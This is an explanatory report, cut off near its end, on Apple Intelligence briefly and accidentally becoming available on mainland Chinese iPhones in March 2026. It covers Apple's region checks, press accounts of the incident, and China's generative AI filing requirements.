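# The brief appearance of Apple Intelligence in China in March 2026

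## What is Apple Intelligence, and why did iPhones in mainland China not have it?

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. It rewrites and summarises text, creates images, translates, condenses notifications and improves how Siri, Apple's voice assistant, handles ordinary language. Apple released it in the United States in October 2024 and in most other countries by spring 2025, but not in mainland China, a term that excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

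In the early hours of 31 March 2026, Beijing time, some people with mainland iPhones could switch on Apple Intelligence, although the national internet regulator had not approved it. It was available for a few hours. Apple withdrew it and blamed a software glitch, according to City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*. The regulator registered the service in July 2026, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* reported. Apple has scheduled the public release for December 2026 with version 27.3 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

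### What it does and where the work happens

On 10 June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of tools built into the phone's ordinary apps (Apple, 2024). Writing Tools rewrite, proofread or summarise text in Mail, Notes and nearly everywhere else a user types. The lock screen shows summaries of long stacks of notifications. Image Playground creates images from descriptions, Genmoji does the same for emoji, and Clean Up can remove a passer-by from the background of a photo. Apple has since added Live Translation for messages and calls. These features require an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 on.

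Much of the work happens in a model on the phone. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, gives the model's size as about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. That is small for a language model, because the phone has to hold it in memory along with everything else. Apple's engineers trained it to work with two bits per parameter rather than sixteen, a common format, which reduces the memory needed for the parameters from six gigabytes to about three-quarters of a gigabyte. They also split the network into two blocks and let the later block reuse intermediate results stored by the earlier one. This cuts both the memory for those results and the wait for the first word of an answer by about 37.5 per cent.

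Requests that are too large for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers, where a bigger model runs on Apple's chips. That model is a "mixture of experts", which means it contains many sub-networks but uses only some of them for each piece of text, so it needs less computation than its full size would suggest. Apple promises that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and do not keep it. It lets outside experts inspect the server code to check this promise, and an iPhone will not connect to a server unless Apple has publicly logged the software running on that server.

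The last layer is an optional service from another company, which in most countries is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Siri can send ChatGPT a question, document or photo if the user agrees, and users can leave the connection off. Visual intelligence, a feature that identifies what the camera is pointed at, can also send users to ChatGPT, or to Google to find out where to buy the item. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's services are available in mainland China.

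### Chinese as a language and China as a region

Apple (2024) released the first features with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024. They were available in most regions to users who set both their device and Siri to US English. The two exceptions were the European Union and mainland China. On 31 March 2025, Apple (2025) extended the features to iPhone users in the EU with iOS 18.4 and added several languages, including Simplified Chinese. It described the features as available in "nearly all regions around the world". Apple (2025) added Traditional Chinese, the script used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, on 4 November.

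Apple's October 2024 announcement listed Chinese among the languages that Apple Intelligence would support from April 2025 onwards, but it did not mention mainland China or promise a launch there. Because Simplified Chinese is the mainland's standard script, the new language was easy to mistake for a Chinese launch. AppleInsider's *China launch for Apple Intelligence seemingly delayed to iOS 18.6* warned in May 2025 that "language support is not the same as country support", but opened by wrongly claiming that Apple had promised the features to China for April. The language setting determines what the model can read and write, which is useful to Chinese speakers in Singapore or San Francisco, but a separate region check in Apple's software determines whether a device may use the model at all.

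According to an Apple support page, Apple Intelligence does not work on devices bought in mainland China, so someone who buys an iPhone in Shanghai cannot use it even after moving to Paris. On devices bought elsewhere, it is unavailable only when the user is in the mainland and their Apple Account is also set to the mainland. A German visitor with a German phone and account can therefore use it in Beijing. A Beijing resident with a mainland account and a phone bought in Hong Kong cannot use it at home but can on a trip to Tokyo.

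9to5Mac's *PSA*, a notice published after iOS 18.4 came out, described a reader who had bought an iPhone on a visit to China and still could not find Apple Intelligence in the settings after leaving the country. Such phones have model numbers ending in CH/A. The block was also stricter than the one Apple had used in Europe. Before the EU release, Europeans could get the features fairly easily by opening an American App Store account, according to heise online's *Apple devices from China*. No change of account or settings made them available on a mainland iPhone.

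The phones were capable of running the features. Apple promises on its support page that supported devices already bought in the mainland will be able to activate "a core set" of them once the service is available there. Apple had not yet allowed owners to use the features, and was itself waiting for permission to offer them.

### The regulator

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must first put it through a security assessment and have it listed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The press variously calls this listing approval, registration or a licence. ChatGPT and Google's services, including Gemini, are not available in the mainland, so Apple could not offer the same version it sold elsewhere and had to find local partners, chiefly Alibaba.

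These rules apply to the mainland. Parts of Apple Intelligence, including the writing and image tools, were already working in Hong Kong by March 2026, as The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* noted. Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* gives the missing registration as the reason Chinese customers never got the features. Apple's statement on the day of the March appearance is compatible with that but less specific, saying only that a mainland release would depend on regulatory approval.

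### The dates that passed

Apple did not announce a release date for mainland China before the March appearance. The dates in circulation came from press reports, mainly by Bloomberg and its Apple reporter Mark Gurman, that relied on unnamed sources. These dates are evidence of what Apple was planning at the time, but each assumed a decision by the CAC that Apple did not control.

The first of these targets was May 2025. On 14 February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple wanted to bring the features to China by the middle of the year, perhaps as early as May (Li, 2025, *Apple Intelligence Could be Available in China in May*). Bloomberg's sources were "people with knowledge of the matter", according to MacTrast's *Alibaba & Baidu to be Local Apple Intelligence Partners in China* (2025). They said that Apple had teams in China and the United States adapting the software and that it still faced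 regulatory hurdles.

That spring, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence for China*, Gurman expected the features in iOS 18.5, with iOS 18.6 as the fallback. By 5 May Apple had released four test versions of iOS 18.5 without switching on the features in China, and Bloomberg now expected them in iOS 18.6, in June at the earliest. MacRumors' *iOS 18.6 Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 June that Apple and Alibaba's application was stuck at the CAC, a delay the newspaper linked to trade tensions with the United States. The middle of the year passed without a release.

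The next target was the end of 2025. On 7 September, two days before Apple presented the iPhone 17, Gurman wrote that the company planned to include the Chinese features in iOS 26.1 or iOS 26.2. (Apple had changed its numbering, so iOS 26 came directly after iOS 18.) 9to5Mac's *Apple planning to launch Apple Intelligence in China before end of 2025* quoted Gurman as writing that Apple was "actively testing the features with employees in China". This suggests that a working version existed by then, which makes the target better founded than the one for May. Gurman still thought another delay was plausible.

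Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said at a finance forum in Shanghai on Saturday 18 October 2025 that Apple was "working on getting [Apple Intelligence] into China right now", according to the technology journalist Jim Love's *Cook says Apple working to bring AI to China* (2025). Cook offered no timeline. TechNode's *Apple CEO Tim Cook says Apple Intelligence is accelerating its entry into the Chinese market* (2025), which drew on a Chinese report, said Cook had described Apple as stepping up its efforts, a stronger claim than the quoted words support. Cook's remark publicly confirmed that the work was under way, which people who followed Gurman had known for months. During the same trip, Cook discussed data security and cloud services with China's minister of industry and information technology, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2025), although the CAC was responsible for the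 AI filing.

Two weeks later, on 2 November, Gurman reported that the end-of-year target was gone too. Regulators were holding up the process, he wrote, and the Chinese debut had become "a rolling target". Apple now aimed to release it with a rebuilt Siri in iOS 26.4, in spring 2026, rather than in iOS 26.1 or 26.2. Gurman put little weight on the new date. MacTrast's *The New Version of Siri Will ‘Lean’ on Google’s Gemini* quotes him as saying, "There's not a single person at Apple who could tell you for sure". The reported date had moved back by roughly a year in about nine months.

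A further sign was a feedback form for Apple Intelligence that appeared on Apple's website in late November 2025 and required a phone number beginning with +86, China's country code. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025), dated 25 November, took this to mean that the form was for people in China rather than Chinese speakers in general, which seems right. The form covered Writing Tools, Clean Up, notification summaries, suggested replies in Mail and Messages, and summaries of emails, web pages and recorded calls. MacRumors did not list Image Playground or ChatGPT among the features.

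Apple took the form down after the report and announced nothing. The form is stronger evidence than the unnamed sources because anyone could look at it while it was up, but it shows only that Apple was preparing to support Chinese users of the service. It gave no date, and the test versions of iOS 26.2 at the time contained no sign of the Chinese features.

By the end of March 2026, every target date except spring had passed. According to The Next Web, Gurman believed the Chinese service had been technically ready for months and lacked only approval.

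## What happened on 30 and 31 March 2026?

Around midnight Beijing time between Monday 30 and Tuesday 31 March 2026, some owners of mainland Chinese iPhones found that the "Siri" page in their settings was now called "Apple Intelligence and Siri" and had a switch at the top to turn on Apple Intelligence. People who turned it on could download the AI model to their phones and try the features. The Apple Intelligence entry disappeared within a few hours.

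Reports give different dates because they were written in different time zones. Midnight in Beijing at the start of Tuesday 31 March was noon on Monday in New York and 9 a.m. on Monday at Apple's headquarters in California. IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval* (2026) gives the date as 30 March. Abdullahi's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)* (2026) says Chinese users tried the features "for a few hours on Monday", though it was already Tuesday in China. TechNode, which covers the Chinese technology industry, and The Next Web both place the appearance early on Tuesday.

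### From the first posts to the withdrawal

According to City News Service, several users posted in the early hours that they could activate Apple Intelligence on mainland phones. CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* puts the start at about midnight but gives no exact time. One of the posts came from L0vetodream, an X account well known for leaks about Apple. AppleInsider (2026) noted that the screenshots in circulation showed a settings page with the same layout and labels as in English-speaking countries.

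Some of the English-language press took this for the long-awaited launch. In *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, an article for 9to5Mac, Christoffel acknowledged that the release might be "accidental, or a test", since Apple had announced nothing, but concluded that it was "no mistake" because it seemed widespread. That inference is weak, because a fault in a system that serves a whole region can reach as many phones as a planned release. AppleInsider found no press release and no mention on the front page of Apple's regional App Store. It supposed that Apple was holding back its publicity until iOS 26.5, the next version of the iPhone's software, was ready for the public.

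Bloomberg's Mark Gurman corrected the reports on X, writing that the launch was an error and that Apple had already taken the features offline. AppleInsider added Gurman's report to its article at 4:09 pm Eastern time on 30 March, which was 04:09 on 31 March in Beijing. This is the most reliable time available for any event that night. If AppleInsider was summarising the post in which Gurman also mentioned the withdrawal, Apple had withdrawn the features before 04:09. 9to5Mac put a correction at the top of Christoffel's article and left the original text below it.

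Apple then gave its own explanation during the day in China. Ma (2026) reported it in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily that was last updated at 17:09.

| Beijing time | New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, about midnight or soon after | 30 March, about noon or soon after | The new settings entry appears and users post screenshots | City News Service, CnTechPost |
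| About three hours later | Mid-afternoon | Apple withdraws the features | CnTechPost |
| 31 March, 04:09 | 30 March, 16:09 | A US news site adds Gurman's correction | AppleInsider |
| 31 March, by 17:09 | 31 March, by 05:09 | China Daily carries Apple's explanation | Ma |

### How long it lasted and who could see it

CnTechPost gives the figure of about three hours but does not say how it arrived at it. The figure fits the other evidence. Three hours from midnight is 3 a.m., roughly an hour before AppleInsider's correction. Abdullahi wrote of "a few hours" and City News Service of "a short period of time". Even if the figure is wrong, the appearance lasted less than a day, because Apple had told China Daily by 17:09 that it had fixed the problem.

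City News Service cites Chinese technology bloggers who saw the new entry on some mainland phones running iOS 26.4, from the iPhone 15 Pro onwards. The entry did not appear on older phones, which cannot run the features. Most reports mention only iPhones, but Ma writes that some iPad users in China could also download and activate the features.

The number of people affected is unknown. Apple gave no figure, and the reports refer to "some" users. Christoffel's impression that the release was widespread was based on posts by people who had the switch, which cannot show what share of eligible phones had it. Gurman's post had more than 320,000 views when City News Service reported on it, but the view count doesn't indicate how many phones were affected. The hour probably limited how many people used the features, since most owners would have been asleep.

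After someone turned on the switch, the phone also had to download the model before the features would work. Some people managed this in time. According to The Next Web, they reported editing photos, using the writing tools, making their own emoji and translating in real time, and the features were labelled as beta.

The withdrawal also affected people who had already downloaded the model. City News Service reports that they "found their access revoked", but does not say whether Apple deleted the model from their phones. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* reports that Apple removed the switch and its documentation.

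### The mix-up with iOS 26.5

Some of the first reports tied the appearance to iOS 26.5. This came from L0vetodream, who said that the new entry had turned up after an installation of that version, and AppleInsider repeated it. The connection was plausible because Apple had just released the first beta of iOS 26.5, a test version for developers. heise online reported that the beta came out in the evening, German time, which is around midnight or later in Beijing. Anyone in China who installed it that night and then found something new in the settings would naturally have attributed the change to the beta.

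The phones running iOS 26.4 are the best evidence against this. The bloggers cited by City News Service saw the entry on that version, and Christoffel also thought a phone needed iOS 26.4. Thurrott's *Apples Releases the 26.4 Versions of iOS, iPadOS, macOS, watchOS, and tvOS* covers it as an ordinary release, with new emoji and additions to Apple's music and podcast apps. If people could turn on Apple Intelligence without the beta, the beta did not make it available. L0vetodream may still have reported accurately what was on the screen, since a phone with iOS 26.5 could have received the entry at the same time as the others. Gurman also explicitly ruled out a connection with the beta.

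CnTechPost wrote that the features went to users who had updated their phones on 31 March, which implies that an update delivered them. The other reports suggest that a phone needed a recent version of iOS to show the entry but did not have to install anything that night.

### Gurman's account

Gurman published the explanation in two steps. MacTech's *Apple accidentally rolls out Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) quotes the first post, in which he wrote that Apple Intelligence had "launched in China in error". He said it had been ready for months, but Apple did not yet have the regulator's approval. He added that no launch was imminent, that the appearance was unrelated to the iOS 26.5 beta, and that Apple had taken the features offline. He stated all this as fact and named no source in the post.

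In a follow-up post, Gurman gave reasons for thinking the release was accidental. Benzinga's *Mark Gurman Dismisses Apple Intelligence China Launch As Error* quotes him as writing that Apple "wouldn't launch AI in its most important market without an announcement". According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026), he also argued that Apple would not launch it in the middle of the night, local time, and that the features relied on Google's reverse image search, which is blocked in China. City News Service reported these reasons but not the flat statement in his first post, so its report made him sound less certain, saying he "suggested" that the release "may have been accidental".

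The hour is the weakest of the three reasons, because software that Apple releases in the Californian morning normally reaches China around midnight, as the iOS 26.5 beta did that same night. It counts for more if one assumes that Apple would have timed a launch meant for China to suit people there. The lack of an announcement is better evidence, because Apple had announced the earlier expansions of Apple Intelligence and had good reason to publicise this one. The dependence on Google is the strongest evidence, since a version that Apple had finished for the mainland would hardly have relied on a service that does not work there.

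Later events also bore out what Gurman wrote about the timing, since the regulator did not register the service until July.

### Apple's account

Apple gave its explanation to Chinese news organisations. City News Service, citing the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily, reported Apple as saying that a software fault had briefly made the features available to some users in the mainland. Apple said it had quickly fixed the fault and had not formally launched the service there. CnTechPost, citing another Chinese outlet, Cailian, reported Apple as saying that Chinese devices had briefly been able to download and enable the features.

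Two articles from August preserve part of the Chinese wording. 王 (2026), *苹果中国官网，已删除Apple智能接入阿里千问手册*, Wang Jing's report for National Business Daily, quotes Apple's reply to the newspaper in March. Apple said that the timing of the launch "依监管部门审批情况而定" (depends on the regulators' approval) and that the company was "正在积极推进落地中国" (actively working to bring it to China). The English quotation that CnTechPost took from Cailian matches this clause by clause. Since two outlets received the same sentence, Apple had probably prepared it for the press.

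Lin Wenqi's report for Southern Metropolis Daily, *上线仅一天，苹果中国官网下线Apple智能使用阿里千问* (林, 2026), quotes the same reply with one extra character that doesn't change the meaning. The report adds little confirmation because the passage around the quotation is almost identical to the one in 王, which National Business Daily had published a few hours earlier that day.

The sentence about approval does not mention a fault, so anyone who saw only that part could have missed Apple's admission of one. China Daily gives the fullest account of the fault. According to Ma, Apple said that a bug had momentarily given users access to AI models "normally available only in other regions". Apple also said it was taking part in China's regulatory process for AI models and looked forward to offering the service once it had clearance. It did not say what the bug was or what had caused it.

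Apple and Gurman agree that the release was a mistake and that the service had not been approved. Only Gurman said that the service had been ready for months and that no launch was imminent. Apple did not confirm or deny either claim, and left the launch date to the regulator.

### Support staff

Reporters also called Apple's customer support. City News Service reports that a support specialist told Xinhuanghe, a Chinese news outlet, that Apple had not officially introduced Apple Intelligence in mainland China, and that the specialist had no details about the language model or technology behind it. IBTimes UK reports that a customer service representative said the brief appearance of AI functions after a system update was a "normal technical situation" and not a sign that the service was available.

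These remarks are weak evidence of what had happened inside Apple. In August, after Apple had briefly published a help page about the Chinese service, a support worker whom 王 telephoned said that Apple tells staff about new features in advance, and that since nobody had told them anything, the feature was not yet there. If the same was true in March, support staff could reliably say that they knew of no planned launch, but they had no particular knowledge of the fault. The phrase "normal technical situation" is also hard to reconcile with Apple's own description of the incident as a bug that needed fixing.

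### Why some outlets wrote that Apple had not commented

Apple replied to the Chinese press on Tuesday, but several English-language articles give the impression that it stayed silent. Benzinga wrote that Apple "did not immediately respond" to its questions, which was accurate when the article appeared. The article includes the price of Apple's shares in after-hours trading on Monday, so it appeared after the American stock market closed at 4 p.m. in New York. That was 4 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing, and Apple's replies came later that day.

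Abdullahi's article, dated 31 March, states that Apple "has not made an official statement", but China Daily had published a statement from Apple by 05:09 New York time that morning. Either Abdullahi's sentence was already out of date or it referred to a formal public announcement. The Next Web wrote that Apple did not respond to requests for comment, which can be true even though Apple had answered other reporters. IBTimes UK was more precise, writing that Apple had not published a formal statement "explaining the erroneous rollout in detail". This is consistent with the Chinese reports, in which Apple answered journalists but did not explain the cause.

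## What were the phones running, and how could it have been switched on by mistake?

Apple called the March appearance a bug but did not describe the bug, so the best evidence of what the phones were running is what people saw on them. The two main possibilities are that Apple released a finished Chinese version too early, or that its region check failed and mainland iPhones received the international version offered in most other countries. The international version connects to ChatGPT and Google, while Apple planned the Chinese one around Alibaba and Baidu.

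### What people could do with the features

The Next Web reported that people who downloaded the model before Apple withdrew the features could use several of the tools. The mainland phones therefore had working AI software behind the new settings entry.

The fact that the features worked does not show which version the phones were running, because Apple's own models would handle much of the processing in either case. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* reported that the on-device models in the planned Chinese version would remain Apple's. Apple confirmed that the features run on its own models when it announced the December release, according to *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026).

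City News Service reviewed users' posts and found real-time translation, visual intelligence, photo clean-up, writing tools, AI-generated emoji and Image Playground. On the iPhone 16 and later models, people could reportedly open visual intelligence with the camera control button on the side of the phone. CnTechPost compiled a very similar list from screenshots, but it did not include Image Playground, so the evidence that mainland phones had that feature comes only from the posts City News Service reviewed.

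If mainland phones had Image Playground in March, they were running something different from the version Apple later prepared for China, which is now due for release. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says that this version will lack both Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji. Image Playground is also missing from Constantin's list.

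That does not prove they were running the international version. Apple could have planned to include Image Playground in China and dropped it between March and October. Image Playground was also missing from the feedback form of November 2025, but the form is a poor guide to Apple's plans, because the list MacRumors took from it also lacked Genmoji, Live Translation and visual intelligence, all of which Apple has since announced for China.

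The look of the settings page doesn't show whether the phones were running the international version or a Chinese one. AppleInsider noted that the layout matched the English-language one, as it would in the international version, but Apple would probably have kept the same design for China. The Chinese text isn't evidence of a Chinese version either, since Apple had added Simplified Chinese to the international version a year earlier.

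City News Service describes the software as a beta "labeled for the Chinese mainland". If Apple's on-screen label mentioned the mainland, that would be good evidence of a Chinese version. But the phrase could equally have come from the people who posted about the software. The Next Web mentions only a beta label and the name "Apple Intelligence and Siri".

### Google and ERNIE

The reports link the March software to Google, through the international version, and to Baidu, through the planned Chinese version.

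Gurman cited the reliance on Google's reverse image search, which finds similar pictures or matching products on the web, as a reason for thinking the release was a mistake. Abdullahi noted that Apple Intelligence uses Google's service in other markets. According to BGR, Baidu was to handle visual intelligence and search in the planned Chinese version. A phone that offered Google's search was therefore working like one sold abroad.

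The strength of this evidence depends on how Gurman knew. The Next Web wrote that the feature relied on Google "as briefly deployed", which implies that someone had seen Google on a mainland phone that night. MacRumors wrote only that the feature "currently uses" Google's search, which could describe Apple Intelligence in general. If Gurman inferred this from how the feature works abroad, the argument is circular, because it assumes that the mainland phones had the international version. A screenshot from a mainland phone with Google's name on it would avoid this problem, even if it showed no results, since the mainland blocks Google and the search would normally fail there.

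Other evidence suggests that the phones were using a Baidu model. City News Service reported on screenshots from users who asked which model they were talking to and were told it was based on ERNIE, Baidu's family of models. According to AppleInsider, L0vetodream, the leaker who posted about the appearance early on, also believed that Apple was using Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot built on ERNIE. AppleInsider gave no reason for this belief. L0vetodream may have seen the same kind of answer, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

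Apple and Baidu were working together, so the screenshots are not absurd. AppleInsider says one deal between them reportedly faltered in December 2024 over technical problems and differences about privacy. But in July 2026 a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post that the company was developing features for Apple Intelligence in China, as Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) reported. However, Baidu was expected to handle search and visual intelligence, and MacTech, writing on the day of the appearance, expected the Chinese version to rely on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen or one of Apple's models should have answered typed questions in that version, so the name ERNIE is surprising even if Apple had released it by accident.

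### Why a model can get its own name wrong

A language model answers by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It cannot look up which company made it or which server it is running on. It can give its name reliably only if its developer trained it to do so or put the name in the hidden instructions that precede the user's question. Otherwise, it produces whatever usually follows such a question in the text it was trained on.

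The web contains many copied Chinese conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ERNIE or Qwen, and a model trained on them can repeat the introduction as if it were its own. One of Apple's models could therefore have answered "ERNIE" to a question in Chinese without any involvement from Baidu. Conversely, a company that uses another firm's model can instruct it to give the company's own brand name.

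The screenshots have other weaknesses. They came from people who claimed to have used the feature, and a screenshot of a text answer is easy to fake. City News Service does not specify whether the answer came from Siri, a writing tool or a separate chatbot, which could use different models on the same phone.

Anyone with an iPhone bought outside the mainland could have asked it the same question in Chinese for comparison. If that phone had also answered "ERNIE", the screenshots would not be evidence about the mainland version. A record of the servers that a mainland phone contacted would have been stronger evidence.

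### How a region check works

Apple sells nearly the same phone everywhere but has to block some features in some countries. It publishes these rules on its support pages but does not publish how its software applies them. Outside developers have worked out much of this. hsu.cy's *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024) describes a system that collects several facts about a phone and compares them with a rule for each restricted feature.

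These facts include the place of sale, which the phone stores as a code for the market it was made for, and the country set for the user's Apple Account. The phone also estimates which country it is in, using its location, the mobile network, nearby Wi-Fi access points and the country detected by nearby devices. Pixel Envy's *How iOS Geographically Restricts New Features* quotes the developer Adam Demasi, who says that several sources have to agree on where a person is. The system can also check the language settings and whether the phone is powerful enough to run the AI models.

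hsu.cy found that in September 2024 the rule for Apple Intelligence excluded every device with the Chinese market code and required the phone and Siri to be set to English. Apple has since dropped the English requirement. The analysis relied on a developer's reconstruction of Apple's code, so it may be incomplete, but the exclusion matches the rule Apple gives its customers. That rule was still in place shortly before the March appearance. On 25 February 2026, someone quoted it in full on Apple's Chinese support forum, in reply to a user asking where to switch on Apple Intelligence (天运288's *appleintelligence怎么哪里打开*).

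Under this rule, two conditions blocked Apple Intelligence for an ordinary iPhone owner in Shanghai. The phone's place of sale excluded it, and even if the software had misidentified it as a foreign phone, the combination of the owner's location and mainland account would have ruled it out. An error in the phone's detected location or market code alone therefore could not have switched the feature on. The fault must have affected both conditions, and the simplest explanation is a mistake in the rule itself, or in the step that applies it, rather than in the data about each phone.

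### How a feature can come and go without an update

Apple can change some of these rules without changing the phone's software. kirb.me's *iOS eligibility features* (2024) explains that a file on Apple's servers sets the conditions for features limited to certain countries. Apple can edit the file at any time, and active devices should apply the new version within a few days.

This works because the code for a feature can already be on the phone, hidden until the conditions are met. When Apple changes the conditions, the phone reads the new file and the entry appears in the settings. The owner can then turn the feature on and download the AI model. If Apple changes the conditions back, the phone hides the entry again. Apple needed a switch of this kind for China anyway, because it had promised that phones already sold there would be able to activate Apple Intelligence once the service launched.

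A different fault on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air shows how much Apple Intelligence depends on Apple's servers. heise online's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17* describes owners who lost the features after a few days. Their phones asked them to download the model again, but the download stalled. Apple apparently fixed the fault on its end, without a software update. On the mainland phones, features appeared where they should have been blocked, but in both cases access changed without a change to the operating system.

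A change on Apple's servers would also explain why only some mainland users reported the new entry. Phones do not all fetch a new file at the same time, so Apple could have corrected a mistake before most phones received it. But if phones can take days to apply a change, Apple should not have been able to remove the features everywhere in about three hours. Perhaps phones check for changes more often than kirb.me suggests, or Apple also cut off access in some other way.

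In 2024, hsu.cy found that most of the rule for Apple Intelligence was written into the operating system rather than the file that Apple can edit remotely. If that was still true in March 2026, editing the file would not have been enough to lift the block. Apple has since revised the rule to admit more languages and regions, and may have moved it to the file in the process. The feature's quick disappearance suggests that Apple could control it remotely in some way, but it is unclear how.

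### An early release or a failed check?

Apple could have remotely turned on a finished Chinese version before it had permission, or remotely removed the block on the international version. People should have found different things on their phones in each case.

| Evidence | Finished Chinese version released early | Region check failed, international version |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's reference to models from other regions | Conflicts | Fits |
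| Google's image search | Conflicts, since Baidu was to provide this | Fits |
| Image Playground | Fits only if Apple dropped it later | Fits |
| Answers that named ERNIE | Fits in part, since Baidu was a partner | Fits only if the answers were wrong |
| A Chinese version that had been ready for months | Fits | Fits, but has no bearing on what the phones ran |

Much of the press leaned towards the explanation that Apple had released the feature early. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence briefly appears in Chinese mainland before withdrawal* (2026) took the incident as a sign that the feature "may be technically ready for the market". That follows only if the phones were running the Chinese version, because the international one would not have tested Apple's work with Alibaba and Baidu. Gurman's statement that the service had been ready for months is compatible with either explanation, since Apple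 could have finished the Chinese version while mainland phones downloaded the international one.

A help page that Apple published briefly in August 2026 is further, though weaker, evidence against an early release. It explained how to connect Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on a Mac, which required macOS 26.6 or later, according to Matthew Cassinelli's *MacRumors: Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI*. Apple's current systems were at version 26.4 in March, so the connection Apple later documented needed newer software than people had then. But the page was about Macs, and Apple could have rebuilt an earlier version of the connection after March.

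Apple's own account is the best evidence for a failed region check. Ma reported that Apple said the bug had opened up AI models normally available only in other regions, and only Apple could check which models its servers had delivered. Apple had an interest in calling the release an accident, but this detail did little for its reputation, since it meant that people in the mainland had been able to use foreign models the regulator had not cleared. Ma paraphrased the statement, so Apple's exact wording may have been less definite.

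The phones may also have been running an unfinished Chinese version that used Baidu's technology in some places and still used Google's in others. That would explain both the Google search and the ERNIE answers, and it is consistent with IBTimes UK's report that Apple had been looking for local replacements for Google's services. But it is hard to reconcile with Gurman's report that the Chinese version was ready, or with Apple's reference to models from other regions.

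A failed region check is the more likely explanation. It accounts for Apple's statement, the Google search and Image Playground, and the main evidence against it is a model's answer about its own name. The cause of the failure is still unknown, and Apple has never explained whether an employee changed a setting by mistake or a program applied the rule wrongly. It also has not identified the models that the phones downloaded, or disclosed whether any requests from mainland users reached servers abroad.

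## What must a generative AI service do in China before the public may use it?

In March 2026, Apple had not finished the procedure required to offer generative AI to the mainland public, whichever version of Apple Intelligence the mainland phones were running. A company must assess the security of its own service, apply to the regulator in its province, and pass tests there and again at the CAC. It may launch the service once the CAC has put it on its public list. The legal basis is the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August.

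### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Coverage depends on where the users are, so a company with servers abroad must still comply. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

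The rules do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Regulators added this exemption after public comments on their draft, according to *平衡与发展*, a commentary by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The exemption explains how Apple could test the Chinese features with its own employees in 2025, as Gurman reported, without a filing. It does not cover public betas. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide for companies by 崔, 范 and colleagues, warns that the rules contain no exception for tests open to unspecified members of the public.

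Article 17 is narrower, requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", roughly the ability to influence what people think or move them to act together. The Interim Measures do not define the phrase. 崔 and colleagues advise companies to read it broadly, since it can cover any service that gives the public information or lets people interact. They list misjudging it as a common reason for missed filings. The CAC evidently reads it broadly too, because it later filed Apple Intelligence, which is mostly for everyday personal tasks.

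### Three procedures with similar names

Article 17 mentions the algorithm filing but not the generative AI filing, which the regulators developed as a separate procedure. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes both filings and a less demanding registration.

The oldest requirement, the algorithm filing, comes from 2022 rules on algorithms that select, rank or generate what people see online. A company enters an algorithm's purpose and workings in the CAC's online system, along with its own risk assessment, and part of the entry becomes public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that 2023 rules on synthetic media extended this duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service. A phone maker and the supplier of its AI model may therefore both have to file.

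The generative AI filing covers the whole service and the model behind it, and requires far more paperwork and testing. Registration is for a product that calls a model already on the CAC's list, usually through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The company must leave the model unchanged, and if it trains the model further, even lightly, it needs a full filing, according to 崔 and colleagues.

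| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An algorithm's purpose and workings | A service and its model | A product that uses a filed model unchanged |
| Timing | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before launch | Before launch |
| Where the company applies | The CAC's online system | The provincial office, which passes the application to the CAC | The provincial office |
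| Assessment report | On the algorithm | On the whole service | None |

A company can submit an algorithm filing after launch, so having one does not show that it was allowed to launch a chatbot. Algorithm filings are also far more common. The Next Web puts them at more than 5,000, while Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) counts 796 generative AI filings and 481 registrations by the end of February 2026.

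### From the provincial office to the CAC's list

An applicant first contacts its provincial internet regulator, or the city regulator in Beijing or Shanghai. Local practice varies. Beijing's office tests the model on site before it hands over the application form. Guangdong's office holds a similar trial, and the company should bring two or three people from its product, compliance and algorithm teams, according to 崔 and colleagues.

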